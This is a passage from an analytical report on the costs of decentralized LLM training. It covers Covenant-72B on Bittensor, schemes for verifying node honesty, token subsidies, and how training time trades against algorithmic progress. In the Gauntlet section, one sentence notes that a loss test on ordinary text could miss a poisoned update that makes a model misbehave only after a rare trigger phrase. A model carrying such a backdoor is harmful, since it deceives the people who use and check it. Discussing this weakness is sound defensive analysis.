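A developer can save the expense of checkpoints and duplicate calculations by accepting some damage to the model. In *All is Not Lost*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) replace lost layers with a weighted average of the neighbouring ones, then repair the damage through further training. At failure rates of 5–10 per cent, this method reached the target quality up to 12 per cent sooner than duplicating calculations did. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for a model the size of Covenant-72B.

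In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. *RLBoost* (2025) keeps the learning on reserved GPUs and uses interruptible ones only to help generate answers, which are easy to replace. Losing an interruptible GPU interrupts some answers but leaves the model intact. This doesn't help with pretraining, where a model learns from existing text and has no separate generation stage.

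### Paying twice for the same work

Full replication, which volunteer science projects can use, runs each task on two nodes and compares the results. This limits k to 0.5, so each useful FLOP costs the pool twice as much, before any other losses. The check fails if both nodes return the same false answer, and honest nodes' results may differ slightly because different GPUs round numbers differently.

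Repeating only some tasks is cheaper. If a network repeats a share r of its tasks, k = 1 ÷ (1 + r), so repeating one task in 20 lowers k only to 0.95.

Proof of learning applies spot checks to training. A node keeps records of its progress, and a checker repeats some of the steps. If the node faked a share c of its steps and the checker picks n at random, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − c)^n

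A node that faked a tenth of its steps would have a 35 per cent chance of passing ten checks, but only a 4 per cent chance of passing 30. Running 30 checks in 3,000 steps adds 1 per cent to the computation.

Sending a checker the data it needs to repeat a node's training steps can be harder than repeating them. To repeat a step, the checker needs the node's parameters and optimizer state from just before it. These take up 180 gigabytes for a 13-billion-parameter model, so at the same ratio they would take up about one terabyte for a 72-billion-parameter model. Uploading that at 110 megabits a second would take about 20 hours.

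Verde, from the company Gensyn, uses refereed delegation, in which several nodes do the same task. If their results differ, a referee finds the first calculation on which they disagree and repeats only that one. The referee needs little computing power, but giving every task to two nodes still halves k. If all the nodes on a task collude to return the same wrong result, the referee never checks it.

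TOPLOC, from Prime Intellect, checks generated text. The node sends a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate results, and a validator runs the finished text through the model and compares its own results with the fingerprint. The validator can process all the tokens at once, which is much faster than generating them one by one. A match is good evidence that the node used the right model, but it doesn't prove that the node chose each token fairly. TOPLOC also doesn't check training updates.

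Allen and colleagues describe two ways to check a node's work without repeating it. Secure hardware can certify that a chip ran a particular program, and a cryptographic proof can show that a calculation is correct. Checking such a proof typically takes much less computing than redoing the calculation. But the node has to produce the proof, which for a large neural network can take far more computing than the original work.

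Dishonest nodes can also steal the model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) splits a model between nodes and keeps changing the pieces so that parts copied at different times don't fit together. This added 1.6 per cent to training time in tests on models of up to about a billion parameters. The method protects the investment in the model but doesn't show whether a node trained honestly.

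### How Gauntlet judges an update

Covenant-72B used Gauntlet, which tests whether a node's update improves the model and doesn't try to reproduce the node's calculations. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, argue that this leaves participants free to find better ways of training. Exact verification would reject a node that used more data than instructed, even if its update was better. Gauntlet works as follows:

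1. Each node receives its own selection of data, trains on it and uploads an update within a short window.
2. A validator runs cheap checks on many nodes. It looks for late or badly formatted updates and compares a few parameters with its own copy to see whether the node has fallen out of step.
3. For a smaller random group, the validator measures the loss on a small sample of text before and after applying a scaled-down version of the update.
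4. It repeats this test on the data assigned to the node. Honest training should help more on that data than on a random sample. A node that copied someone else's update should show no such advantage.
5. The validator ranks the tested nodes. Scores vary widely between rounds, so it feeds the rankings into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, which builds up a more stable rating over time.
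6. The highest-scoring nodes, at most 20 in Covenant-72B, contribute to the model in that round. The system also scales their updates so that an unusually large one can't dominate the average.

The loss test in step 3 is

score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

where L is the loss, θ the current parameters, Δ the node's update and β a small scaling factor. A positive score means that the update reduced the model's errors on the sample.

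Lidin and colleagues first used Gauntlet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model in a run anyone could join. The validators could test only five nodes per round, while 15 contributed to the model. So at least ten updates entered each round without a fresh loss test, although their nodes had earned good ratings earlier and still faced the checks that need little compute. They acknowledge that the system may miss some malicious behaviour, and that a node can do damage with a single bad update before its rating falls. A loss test on ordinary text would also probably miss an update that made the model misbehave only after a rare phrase.

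The 1.2-billion-parameter model did about as well on tests as one trained in the usual way for the same number of steps, but it may have cost more to train. Gauntlet's participants could process extra data to improve their scores, and nobody measured how much they used. The estimate is 100–200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the ordinary run. At the upper end, the participants would have used two-thirds more computing.

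### How much work did Covenant-72B throw away?

On average, 24.4 nodes submitted updates in each round of Covenant-72B's training, but only 16.9 contributed to the model, so about 31 per cent of submissions went unused. If every node did the same amount of work, k was 0.69, which alone raises the cost of a useful FLOP by 44 per cent.

That is an upper bound on the waste among submitted updates, because a node rejected for copying may have done hardly any training. If half of the unused submissions came from nodes that had trained for the whole round and the rest from nodes that had done nothing, k would be 0.82 and the increase 22 per cent. If none of the rejected nodes had trained, k would be 1. These figures exclude nodes that trained but dropped out before submitting an update.

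Lidin and colleagues kept slightly more nodes active than they needed so they could quickly replace any that left. But spare nodes may not account for most of the unused work. The average of 16.9 contributors was below the limit of 20 even though more than 24 nodes were active, which suggests that many updates failed the checks. The averages aren't enough to confirm this, because some rounds may have had many more nodes than they needed and others too few.

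### A month of checking and moving updates

The loss tests take little computing. Suppose the validator runs four passes of 100,000 tokens for each of five nodes. At two FLOP per parameter per token, that takes about 2.9 × 10^17 FLOP, or 6 per cent of what one node does in a round. But the validator still needs enough memory for the whole model, so the estimate below assumes it uses a full server with eight B200s. Each additional validator would add the cost of another server.

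Data transfer could cost more. Each Covenant-72B update was about 2 gigabytes, and each node had to download around 16 from the others. Across 24.4 nodes, that comes to about 0.78 terabytes a round, or 1.6 petabytes in a 30-day month.

The table prices all the nodes at October's B200 rental rate of $5.93. The storage price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, the transfer price of 5 cents per gigabyte, and the one-month retention of every update are assumptions.

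| Monthly cost (calculated) | Without transfer fees | With transfer fees |
|---|---|---|
| Training nodes, 195 B200s | $833,000 | $833,000 |
| One validator, 8 B200s | $34,000 | $34,000 |
| Storage, up to 100 terabytes | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Downloads, 1.6 petabytes | $0 | $80,000 |
| Overhead, o | 0.04 | 0.14 |

Covenant-72B used Cloudflare's R2 storage, which has no download fees, so the first column fits it better. Neither column includes staff costs. With a provider that charges for downloads, transfer fees would take a growing share of spending as the network expanded. With 100 contributing nodes, they would equal about 59 per cent of the GPU bill.

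Together, unused work and overhead multiply the cost of a useful FLOP by (1 + o) ÷ k. The cost would rise by 4 per cent if no rejected node had trained and downloads were free, and by 64 per cent if every rejected node had trained and the network paid for downloads. It would rise by about 27 per cent if downloads were free and half of the unused submissions represented real work.

### Don't large clusters fail all the time?

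Failures in a scattered pool and in Meta's cluster need to be compared per GPU-hour. Meta's cluster stopped about every three hours, but with 16,384 GPUs, that was only one interruption per 51,000 GPU-hours. At a loss rate of 10 per cent of machines an hour, Bamboo's single-GPU machines disappeared about once every ten GPU-hours, some 5,000 times as often. The two rates aren't comparable, though, because a provider could reclaim Bamboo's machines, whereas Meta's stopped only when something broke.

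Servers in a pool can be as reliable as those in a cluster. At Meta's failure rate, Covenant-72B's 195 GPUs would be interrupted about once every 11 days, as would a cluster of the same size. But Covenant-72B had at least 70 different participants over about three months, so nodes probably came and went more often than hardware failures would explain. Each departure wasted only a few GPU-hours, because the other nodes held whole copies of the model.

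At Meta's scale, this would help the pool, because a hardware failure would stop one server instead of 16,384 GPUs. The network could avoid most of the roughly 10 per cent of computing time that a large cluster loses. That would lower the cost per useful FLOP by up to 10 per cent, which is less than the 27 per cent that unused work and validators add in the middle case.

A company can also use low-communication training inside its own cluster, so that one group of GPUs keeps working when another fails. It would get much of the same protection without paying for validators to detect cheating.

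## Who pays when contributors are rewarded in tokens?

At October 2026 rental prices, the 195 B200s in the Covenant-72B run would cost about $833,000 a month. Covenant AI, the company behind the run, didn't rent them; their owners received newly issued tokens from Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network. A project like this can look almost free to its sponsor, even though the GPUs wear out and use electricity as they would anywhere else.

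Suppose a network has a million tokens worth $10 each, issues another 50,000 and gives them to GPU owners. If the market still values the whole network at $10 million, each token is now worth $9.52. The GPU owners have gained about $476,000, and the existing holders have lost the same amount through dilution. The GPU owners have bills to pay in dollars, so many sell their tokens, and the buyers provide the cash. Holders as a group gain overall only if the training adds more to the network's value than they lost through dilution.

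### How new tokens reach a GPU owner

Bittensor's main token is TAO. The network has 128 subnets, each with its own task and its own token, and Covenant AI trained its model on Subnet 3, called Templar. Bittensor's *Emission*, a documentation page last edited three days before the run began, describes how new tokens reach participants:

1. With every block, the network creates new TAO and divides it among the subnets. Each subnet's share is the price of its token divided by the sum of all subnet token prices.
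2. The TAO goes into the subnet's pool, which also holds subnet tokens. Anyone can swap one for the other there.
3. The network also creates new subnet tokens. Some go into the pool, in proportion to the new TAO so that the price stays the same. Up to one more per block goes to participants.
4. About every 72 minutes, the participants receive the tokens that have built up. The subnet's owner gets 18 per cent and the contributors, whom Bittensor calls miners, get 41 per cent. The other 41 per cent goes to validators and to holders who stake tokens with them, which means committing the tokens in return for a share of the rewards.

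A contributor who wants dollars sells subnet tokens to the pool for TAO, then sells the TAO on an exchange.

Bittensor has since changed the first step twice. From November 2025, a subnet's share of TAO depended on how much TAO holders were moving into or out of its token. In June 2026 the network returned to prices, with a penalty for subnets that withhold their contributors' rewards. According to Bittensor's *Emissions*, the current formula is

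share of new TAO = p × (1 − b) ÷ sum of p × (1 − b) over all subnets

where p is the subnet token's smoothed price and b is the share of contributors' rewards that the subnet withholds. Withholding rewards, usually called burning, lets a subnet pay its contributors less than the full 41 per cent.

### What Covenant-72B's contributors received

Bittensor produces a block every 12 seconds, or 7,200 a day, so Templar's participants received up to 7,200 subnet tokens a day. The contributors' 41 per cent share was at most 2,952. The TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* reports that the subnet burned half of this share during the run, which leaves at most 1,476 tokens a day. The publication covers Bittensor for its supporters and doesn't give a source for the burn figure.

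The dates are less certain. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* says the run began on 12 September 2025, and The TAO Daily reported it complete on 23 January 2026, 133 days later. Covenant-72B's roughly 6,000 rounds of 21 minutes add up to only about 90 days. Pauses, restarts or a late announcement may explain the remaining weeks, and the network would have kept issuing tokens during any pause.

Templar's token traded at $7.51 on 14 December, according to TokenRadar. The percentage changes on that page and in TokenRadar's *τemplar (SN3)* imply prices of about $8.53 in mid-November and $8.98 in mid-January. The three prices average $8.34. None is from September or October, when the price may have been much higher, since the token had reached $44.47 in June. The high case below assumes $17 for those weeks.

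The rental value covers all 195 B200s active in an average round, at $2.75 an hour each. That rate is the middle of SemiAnalysis' range for B200 contracts in August 2025, shortly before the run began.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of payment | 90 | 90 | 133 |
| Subnet tokens to contributors per day | 1,476 | 1,476 | 1,476 |
| Average token price | $7.51 | $8.34 | $11.60 |
| Value paid to contributors (calculated) | $1.0 million | $1.1 million | $2.3 million |
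| Rental value of 195 B200s (calculated) | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $1.7 million |
| Payment as a share of rental value | 86% | 96% | 133% |

In the middle case, contributors received about $2.63 per GPU-hour, close to what they could have earned by renting out their machines. Across SemiAnalysis' price range of $2.40–3.10, the payment was between three-quarters and one and a half times the rental value. The computing bought with tokens therefore probably cost about the market price, and other people paid for it.

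Several of these inputs could be wrong. If the subnet burned nothing, contributors received twice as much as estimated. If only the 16.9 nodes that contributed to an average round did any work, the middle payment was $3.80 per GPU-hour. Lidin and colleagues say that some participants supplied more than the eight GPUs assumed here, which would lower the payment per GPU-hour. Bittensor's blockchain records the payouts, so someone with access to the full history could add them up instead of estimating them.

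The market price also overstates what contributors could have collected if they had all sold. On 14 December, trading in Templar's token totaled about $48,000, and the contributors' daily pay was worth $11,000. Selling all of that pay would have accounted for nearly a quarter of the day's trading and probably pushed the price down.

### Where the other tokens went

Contributors received only about a fifth of the tokens set aside for participants. At the average price of $8.34, the day's 7,200 tokens were worth about $60,000:

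| Recipient | Share | Value per day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 20.5% | $12,300 |
| Burned | 20.5% | $0 paid |
| Validators and stakers | 41% | $24,600 |
| Subnet owner | 18% | $10,800 |

For every dollar that went to a GPU provider, the network issued another $2.88 in tokens to the project's owner, validators and stakers. Not all of this was overhead. The owner's share paid for research and engineering, which a company training in a cluster also has to fund. Much of the validators' share went to stakers, whose holdings were being diluted at the same time.

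TokenRadar's figures for 14 December imply about 3.6 million Templar tokens in circulation. At 5,724 new tokens a day after burning, the supply would grow by 4.8 per cent in a month. Someone who held 1 per cent of the tokens without staking them would have 0.95 per cent a month later. A staker would lose less, or even gain at the expense of holders who didn't stake. Leading subnets offer their stakers yields of 40 per cent or more, but much of that yield likewise consists of new tokens and only makes up for dilution.

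### What customers pay

If customers paid enough for what the subnets produce, emissions would be an advance on future income. In *State of Bittensor*, Gaspar (2026) puts the network's revenue at more than $17 million a year. He is a strategist at the crypto brokerage FalconX and owns SubnetStats, the data firm that co-wrote the report. He discloses that he benefits if interest in Bittensor grows.

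In early May 2026, Bittensor was issuing 3,600 TAO a day. At the price of about $279 that Gaspar's figures imply, that came to about $366 million a year, which is about 21 times the network's revenue and roughly 15 per cent of TAO's market value. *Bittensor's On-Chain DeepSeek Moment* (Noda, 2026) gives a similar figure of $360 million, which it attributes to the news site PANews.

Gaspar says the $17 million consists of fees for registering subnets and for transactions on the network, so it comes largely from people who are already taking part, not from customers of AI services. The figure excludes subnets' own sales to customers. He reports that several subnets were on course for more than $1 million a year each in revenue, and that some of the largest, including the GPU marketplace Lium, spent most or all of their revenue on buying back their own tokens. Buybacks support the price at which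 contributors sell their tokens, so customers of those subnets partly fund the contributors' rewards. Covenant AI had no comparable product to sell from its training run because it released the model's parameters for anyone to use.

Noda also repeats a claim about Chutes, a subnet that runs finished models for customers. Chutes advertises prices 85 per cent below those of central providers, but without token emissions it would supposedly cost 1.6 to 3.5 times as much as those providers. Noda, who writes for a company that sells blockchain services, attributes this to an unnamed "independent analysis".

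The claim can't be confirmed from this. If it is right, Chutes charges 15 cents for something that a central provider sells for $1 and that costs $1.60–3.50 to provide, so token holders add roughly $10–22 for every dollar that customers pay. According to Gaspar, no subnet's token has held above 0.10 TAO for long since mid-2025. At that price, Chutes' contributors would receive at most about $30 million a year in tokens, so the claim would fit annual sales of up to $1.4–3.1 million. Gaspar's figures make sales of that size plausible for a leading subnet, but if sales were much higher, the subsidy would be smaller than claimed.

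The unnamed analysis may also have counted all of the subnet's emissions as the cost of the service. At most 41 per cent of emissions go to the people who run the machines, so that method would greatly overstate the cost. Chutes also doesn't train models, so its ratio is weak evidence about Covenant-72B.

Many subnets stopped paying emissions to their contributors, another sign that emissions don't measure the cost of computing. On 16 April 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets were burning at least 99 per cent of their contributors' rewards. Gaspar asks how those contributors were being compensated, and whether the network had been overpaying.

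### A budget that moves with the token price

A subnet's budget is fixed in tokens, but contributors pay their costs in dollars. Templar's token fell to $4.83 in February 2026, recovered to about $25 according to the exchange MEXC, and dropped to a record low of $4.18 in June. DefiLlama's *τemplar (SN3)* listed it at $4.68 in July.

At the July price of $4.68, the 1,476 tokens a day that contributors received during the run would be worth about $6,900. By October, B200 rents had more than doubled, to $5.93 an hour. If the token was still at its July price in October, the same daily payout would have paid for about 48 B200s at the market rate, compared with roughly 195 during the run. Paying out the half of emissions that was burned as well would have raised the October number to 97.

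Halvings also reduce the budget over time. The first TAO halving, in December 2025, cut daily issuance from 7,200 to 3,600. This halved the flow of new TAO into the pools where contributors sell their subnet tokens, but didn't change how many of those tokens they received. Each subnet's token has its own halving once 10.5 million have been issued, which does cut contributors' pay in half. Gaspar expects the oldest subnets to reach that point as early as 2027.

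Under Bittensor's rules, the second TAO halving comes when issuance reaches 15.75 million TAO, 5.25 million more than at the first. At 3,600 TAO a day, this takes about four years from the first halving, which doesn't fit Noda's expected date of December 2026.

### Covenant AI leaves

After the 72-billion-parameter run, Templar burned 95–100 per cent of its contributors' rewards and gave the rest, about $5,000 a day, to whoever submitted the training code with the highest model FLOPs utilization (MFU). Raising MFU was a sensible goal because the network's nodes had averaged around 24 per cent while computing.

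On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, called the network "decentralization theatre" and accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling it. According to Unchained's *Covenant AI Calls Bittensor Decentralization Theatre, Exits Network as TAO Falls 15%*, Dare alleged that Steeves had cut off Covenant AI's income by suspending emissions to its subnets.

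Steeves denied having the power to do this. According to Coin360, he said he had sold some of his tokens in the three subnets because they weren't running and were burning nearly all their rewards. Under the rules at the time, a large sale was enough to reduce a subnet's share of new TAO and would also have lowered the price of its token. A big holder could therefore damage a subnet's funding without any special authority, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem.

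Covenant AI then sold its subnet tokens, and their prices fell by as much as 40 per cent almost at once. Blockport's *Bittensor TAO Drops 25% After Covenant AI Exit, Governance Fight* cites reports that the company sold about 37,000 TAO, worth more than $10 million. That is about nine times the middle estimate of what all contributors to Covenant-72B received, although the company had built up its holdings across three subnets and probably over a longer period. The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder* reports that TAO fell from around $338 to $253, which erased close to $900 million of market value.

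Holders had funded Covenant AI's research through dilution, but they had no contract that kept the company on the network. Steeves has since proposed that subnet owners lock up their tokens for a time to keep control of a subnet. Gaspar points out that owners might get around this by selling their locked tokens privately.

### The trillion-parameter run

The community that took over Subnet 3 renamed it Teutonic and announced a trillion-parameter model. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* reported in April that training would take place in mid-to-late May 2026. In May, Gaspar said work on the subnet had started on a 1-billion-parameter model, a thousandth of the announced size. In late August, Allen and colleagues still named Covenant-72B as the largest model of its kind they knew of, so a trillion-parameter model had probably not appeared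 by then.

Emissions alone could hardly have paid for one. If the model used all its parameters for every token of text, and the subnet matched Covenant-72B's efficiency and amount of training text, the run would have needed about 5.9 million B200-hours. At April's short-term price of $4.95 an hour, that is $29 million. With no burning and a token price of $4.68, the subnet could pay contributors about $13,800 a day, so funding the run would take nearly six years. A mixture-of-experts model would need less computing, and a successful run might have raised the token's price. But a subnet doesn't receive more tokens for training a larger model, so the project depended on investors bidding up the price before or during training.

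### Don't investors subsidize central laboratories too?

Gaspar and Noda answer the criticism of subsidies by comparing Bittensor with companies funded by venture capital. Investors in those companies also cover losses in the hope of later profits, and their stakes are diluted when the company issues more shares. The comparison works well for the price of AI services. If central providers also sell below cost, the 1.6-to-3.5-fold figure for Chutes is the ratio of its full cost to their subsidized prices, and the gap in real costs is smaller.

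The comparison is less helpful for training costs. Investors' money lets a laboratory rent H100s but doesn't lower the market price it pays, which is $2.74 an hour in the reference case. To compare costs fairly, the formula should also use the rental value of Covenant-72B's GPU-hours, or what contributors received for them, rather than the small amount Covenant AI paid.

Investors also get different rights. A shareholder owns part of the company and has a claim on its future profits, while someone who holds a subnet's token may have neither. Gaspar notes that if a project hasn't committed to passing value on to its token, or has raised money from other investors, it can succeed while the token fails. A company also usually raises cash before it rents GPUs, whereas the value of a token network's budget becomes clear only as the network spends it.

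Some decentralized projects raise money from investors. Nous Research closed its Bittensor subnet and raised money at a $1 billion token valuation before training a 40-billion-parameter model on its Psyche network with approved participants. Volunteer projects such as SETI@home run on donated computing and need neither investors nor token buyers, but their volunteers can stop whenever their electricity bills get too high.

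## What does a longer training run cost?

A thousand GPUs running for a week and 20 running for a year each use about 170,000 GPU-hours. At the same prices and losses, the cost formula gives the same result for both. But the 20 GPUs finish the model almost a year later, when other developers may be able to train a better one for less.

### Covenant-72B in three months or in six days

Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The figures that Lidin and colleagues report are enough to estimate how long that should have taken:

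- Each node processed 11.8 million tokens per round, so the average of 16.9 contributing nodes processed about 199 million.
- At that rate, 1.1 trillion tokens took about 5,500 rounds.
- Each round lasted 20 minutes and 70 seconds on top, which adds up to 81 days.

The run may have taken longer, since news of its completion came 133 days after the launch. The token count may explain part of the difference. TAO Daily's *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B* gives roughly 1.2 trillion tokens, which would have taken 88 days. Covenant AI says it can only estimate the count from the number of nodes and the amount of text each should process. It also reports that validators ran out of memory, which caused some nodes to fall out of sync and may account for some of the extra time.

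Low turnout made the run longer too. With 20 contributors in every round, it would have taken 69 days instead of 81.

A cluster of 1,000 B200s at 40 per cent MFU would do the same arithmetic in about six days. Even at the 18 per cent reported for the Beam model, it would take less than two weeks. The six-day run would use about 147,000 GPU-hours, costing $870,000 at October's rental price.

The difference in time matters more for larger models. The startup Arcee AI trained a model with around 400 billion parameters on 2,048 B300s in 33 days, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. A pool of 160 B300s would need about 14 months to supply the same GPU-hours, before any extra losses.

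### Putting a price on the delay

A developer that can rent a cluster has two alternatives to a slow run on a decentralized pool. It can start the cluster run now and use the model while the pool would still be training, or wait and start the cluster run just in time to finish on the same day as the pool, with newer chips and methods. A single run can't do both, so the cost of delay is the larger of the two benefits, not their sum.

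Finishing sooner is worth the model's value per day multiplied by the number of days saved. If a model like Covenant-72B brought in $10,000 a day, finishing 75 days sooner would be worth $750,000. The slower pool would then have to cost less than $120,000 to beat the cluster's $870,000.

The benefit of waiting depends on how quickly training gets cheaper:

price to beat = cluster price ÷ (h × m)^t

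Here t is the extra length of the slow run in years, and h is the factor by which FLOP per dollar grows each year. The factor m is the yearly improvement in training methods. If m is 3, a year's progress cuts the compute needed for a given quality to a third. Epoch AI estimates h at 1.35 and m at 3 (range 2 to 6).

Several other estimates of m are close to 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists an earlier Epoch AI figure equivalent to 2.8 and a guess of about 4 from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei. It also cites a figure of about 3 from Gundlach and colleagues, who start from falling prices and divide out the effect of cheaper hardware. Epoch AI instead measures the training compute needed to reach a set level of performance, so the agreement may be partly luck. Some recent estimates are as high as 60 because they count more of what helps a later developer match an earlier model.

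If a September 2026 claim from Magic holds up, a developer could start a long run with a respected training recipe and find it far too expensive compared with newer ones before the run ended. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) says the company matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $500,000. The evidence is Magic's own measurement of prediction error on text the models hadn't seen, and the advantage over DeepSeek ranged from 45-fold on research papers to 127-fold on mathematics. This compares two companies' recipes, so it doesn't give a yearly rate of improvement.

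The next table applies the formula to the reference cluster's $2.30 per 10^18 useful FLOP.

| Assumed yearly progress | Price to beat, 3 extra months | Price to beat, 12 extra months |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.30 | $2.30 |
| Hardware only, 1.35× | $2.13 | $1.70 |
| Methods only, 3× | $1.75 | $0.77 |
| Hardware 1.35× and methods 3× | $1.62 | $0.57 |
| Methods 3×, H100 rents rising as in 2026 | $1.93 | $1.14 |
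| Methods only, 60× | $0.83 | $0.04 |

The row for rising rents matters because H100 rental prices rose 35 per cent between January and October 2026, equivalent to about 49 per cent a year. A developer who waited got better methods but paid more for each GPU-hour.

With Epoch AI's values for both factors, the pool would have to be 25 per cent cheaper than the cluster to make up for Covenant-72B's extra 75 days. If the run actually took 133 days, the pool would have to be 39 per cent cheaper.

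The formula overstates the penalty when a pool can improve during the run. Covenant AI says that participants sped up their nodes with better code or hardware, and that it then shortened the time allowed for each round. It also changed the training data near the end. But it couldn't replace the model's basic design without restarting the training run.

A long training run also only partly explains why a model is outdated when it is released. TAO Daily says Covenant-72B aimed for roughly the performance of the Llama 2 70B era, and Meta released Llama 2 in 2023. A run of three or four months can't explain a gap of more than two years. Covenant-72B's small compute budget and conventional recipe probably matter more.

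### The longest sensible run

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, asked how long a developer should train a model that has to be ready by a fixed date. Starting earlier allows a longer run, but waiting lets the developer buy better hardware for the same money.

Suppose that FLOP per dollar grows at a continuous rate g a year, and the run lasts L years. Postponing the start by a day loses a share 1/L of the run per year of delay and gains a share g. The two balance when L = 1/g. With better training methods included, the formula becomes

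L = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of methods)

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues calculated that the longest sensible training run was 1.22 years, using continuous annual rates of improvement of 0.281 for hardware and 0.541 for methods. The rate for methods came from image-recognition models, and they suspected that it was too low for language models. Epoch AI has since updated the improvements to 1.35× a year for hardware and 3× a year for methods, equivalent to continuous rates of 0.30 and 1.10. This shortens the longest sensible run to 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

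The answer is sensitive to how fast hardware gets cheaper and how fast methods improve. It would rise to 10.9 months if hardware stopped getting cheaper and fall to 2.7 months if methods improved 60-fold a year (both figures are calculated).

Sevilla and colleagues also considered a developer whose budget grows and who adds new hardware during the run. With the 2022 rates, that gives a run of 10.2 months. New participants can likewise bring newer GPUs to a pool at any time.

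They acknowledge that developers who rent a small share of the available GPUs are an exception to their model, and should wait as long as possible and then train briefly on many GPUs. This exception favours clusters even more strongly, because a small pool can't train this way. They defend the fixed deadline by pointing out that laboratories start at different times, so the largest model in any quarter will come from a laboratory whose training run was close to the best length. That is a good argument about companies racing to train the largest model, but it has little bearing on other projects.

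Actual runs are shorter than the limit, and Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* says they rarely exceed six months. But the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects it to reach the limit around 2027. Developers who want to keep increasing compute at the same pace will then need more chips.

### How much can a pool train in that time?

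Covenant-72B's contributors together averaged about 6.8 × 10^16 FLOP a second, counting time spent waiting. At that rate, they could perform 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 8.6 months. That is about three times what Covenant-72B needed and a twenty-fifth of the compute used to train Meta's largest Llama 3 model.

Epoch AI put the same network at 9 × 10^17 FLOP a second, which is 13 times the rate implied by the run's tokens. Its figure equals the 8-bit peak of 200 B200s, so Epoch AI may have used the chips' maximum speed instead of the speed they achieved. Epoch AI compared the network with Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta, which it put at 3 × 10^20 FLOP a second by assuming that the site reaches only 30 per cent of its 8-bit peak.

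Fairwater would be about 4,400 times as fast as the network actually was on average during the run. The earlier ratio of 3,500 was for a full set of 20 nodes while they were computing. If Fairwater trained in 16-bit arithmetic at the same utilization, it would still be about 2,200 times as fast.

But pools are growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in decentralized runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both rates continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. These rates come from the size of whole runs, so the doubtful throughput figure doesn't affect them.

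Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last that long. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP a second. That is about 36 times the Covenant-72B average, but its protein simulations didn't require the constant exchange of updates that training does. Even a pool that could use all of that throughput for training would need 100 days to perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about enough for a model of GPT-4's generation.

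### Why more nodes don't keep shortening the run

Each node added to Covenant-72B would process another 393,000 tokens per step, so the batch would be larger and the run would need fewer steps. This works well up to the critical batch size, beyond which the model learns less and less from each token added to a step.

Epoch AI cites a formula from Zhang et al. (2024) for how this size grows with the number of training tokens, D:

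batch size in tokens = 17.75 × D^0.47

For 1.1 trillion tokens, the formula gives a limit of 8.1 million tokens per step. Covenant-72B was already close to that, using 7.9 million when 20 nodes contributed. The formula is for ordinary training, and low-communication methods can use somewhat larger batches, but not large enough for thousands of nodes.

In the next table, the batch per node and the steps per round stay the same. We assume that synchronization time grows in proportion to the number of nodes and that every token remains equally useful.

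| Contributing nodes | Tokens per step | Rounds | Minutes per round | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.9 (actual average) | 6.6 million | 5,500 | 21 | 81 days |
| 100 | 39 million | 930 | 26 | 17 days |
| 1,000 | 393 million | 93 | 78 | 5 days |

Going from 100 nodes to 1,000 makes the run only about three times as fast, even with these generous assumptions. In practice, a batch nearly 50 times the critical size would waste much of the data. Covenant-72B's training steps also grew gradually over its first 50 rounds, and doing the same here would leave 43 of the 93 rounds for everything else. Averaging many copies would add a further learning penalty.

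Smaller batches per node would avoid the oversized total batch, but the number of steps would stay high. Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so extra machines can't work on several steps at once. Latency, the delay before even a short message arrives, sets a minimum duration for each step.

For a cluster that splits each layer's arithmetic between GPUs, Epoch AI estimates the minimum latency per step at four delays per layer. Covenant-72B has 80 layers, and Epoch AI assumes a delay of 9 microseconds, so the minimum is about 3 milliseconds per step. Over about 165,000 steps, latency would add only eight minutes.

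A copy of the model spread over 35 home computers would need 34 handovers in the forward pass and 34 in the backward pass. If each handover took 50 milliseconds, the delays would add 3.4 seconds to every step and 6.5 days to the run, and neither faster GPUs nor more homes would reduce them.

Clusters also face limits, but at a much larger scale. Epoch AI calculates that a three-month run becomes inefficient beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, because each chip's share of the work becomes so small that moving data takes longer than the arithmetic. Latency would make such a run impossible beyond 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Larger batches could raise both limits.

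### Waiting for a cluster

The cluster's six days start only once it is available. In early 2026, even 64 GPUs could be hard to find. Researchers at Stanford University have to schedule their dedicated runs around set periods. According to the university's *First Hero Run Concludes; Next Cycle Opens July 2*, one project used 192 H100s for a 32-billion-parameter model, about as many GPUs as Covenant-72B had active at once, and the next period was scheduled to start on 2 July 2026.

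If a developer has to wait 75 days for a cluster, a pool that starts immediately will finish at about the same time, so its users don't lose any months of use. But the developer can keep improving the recipe while waiting, whereas the pool has to commit to most of its recipe on the first day. The cluster's model will therefore be less outdated when the two runs finish.

GPU prices can also rise while a developer waits. Between January and October 2026, better methods would have cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.3 at Epoch AI's rate, but the price of a B200-hour rose by a factor of 2.2, so postponing a run from January to October would have saved almost nothing. A pool that started in January wouldn't necessarily have escaped the increase, because its participants could have left to rent out their GPUs at the higher price.

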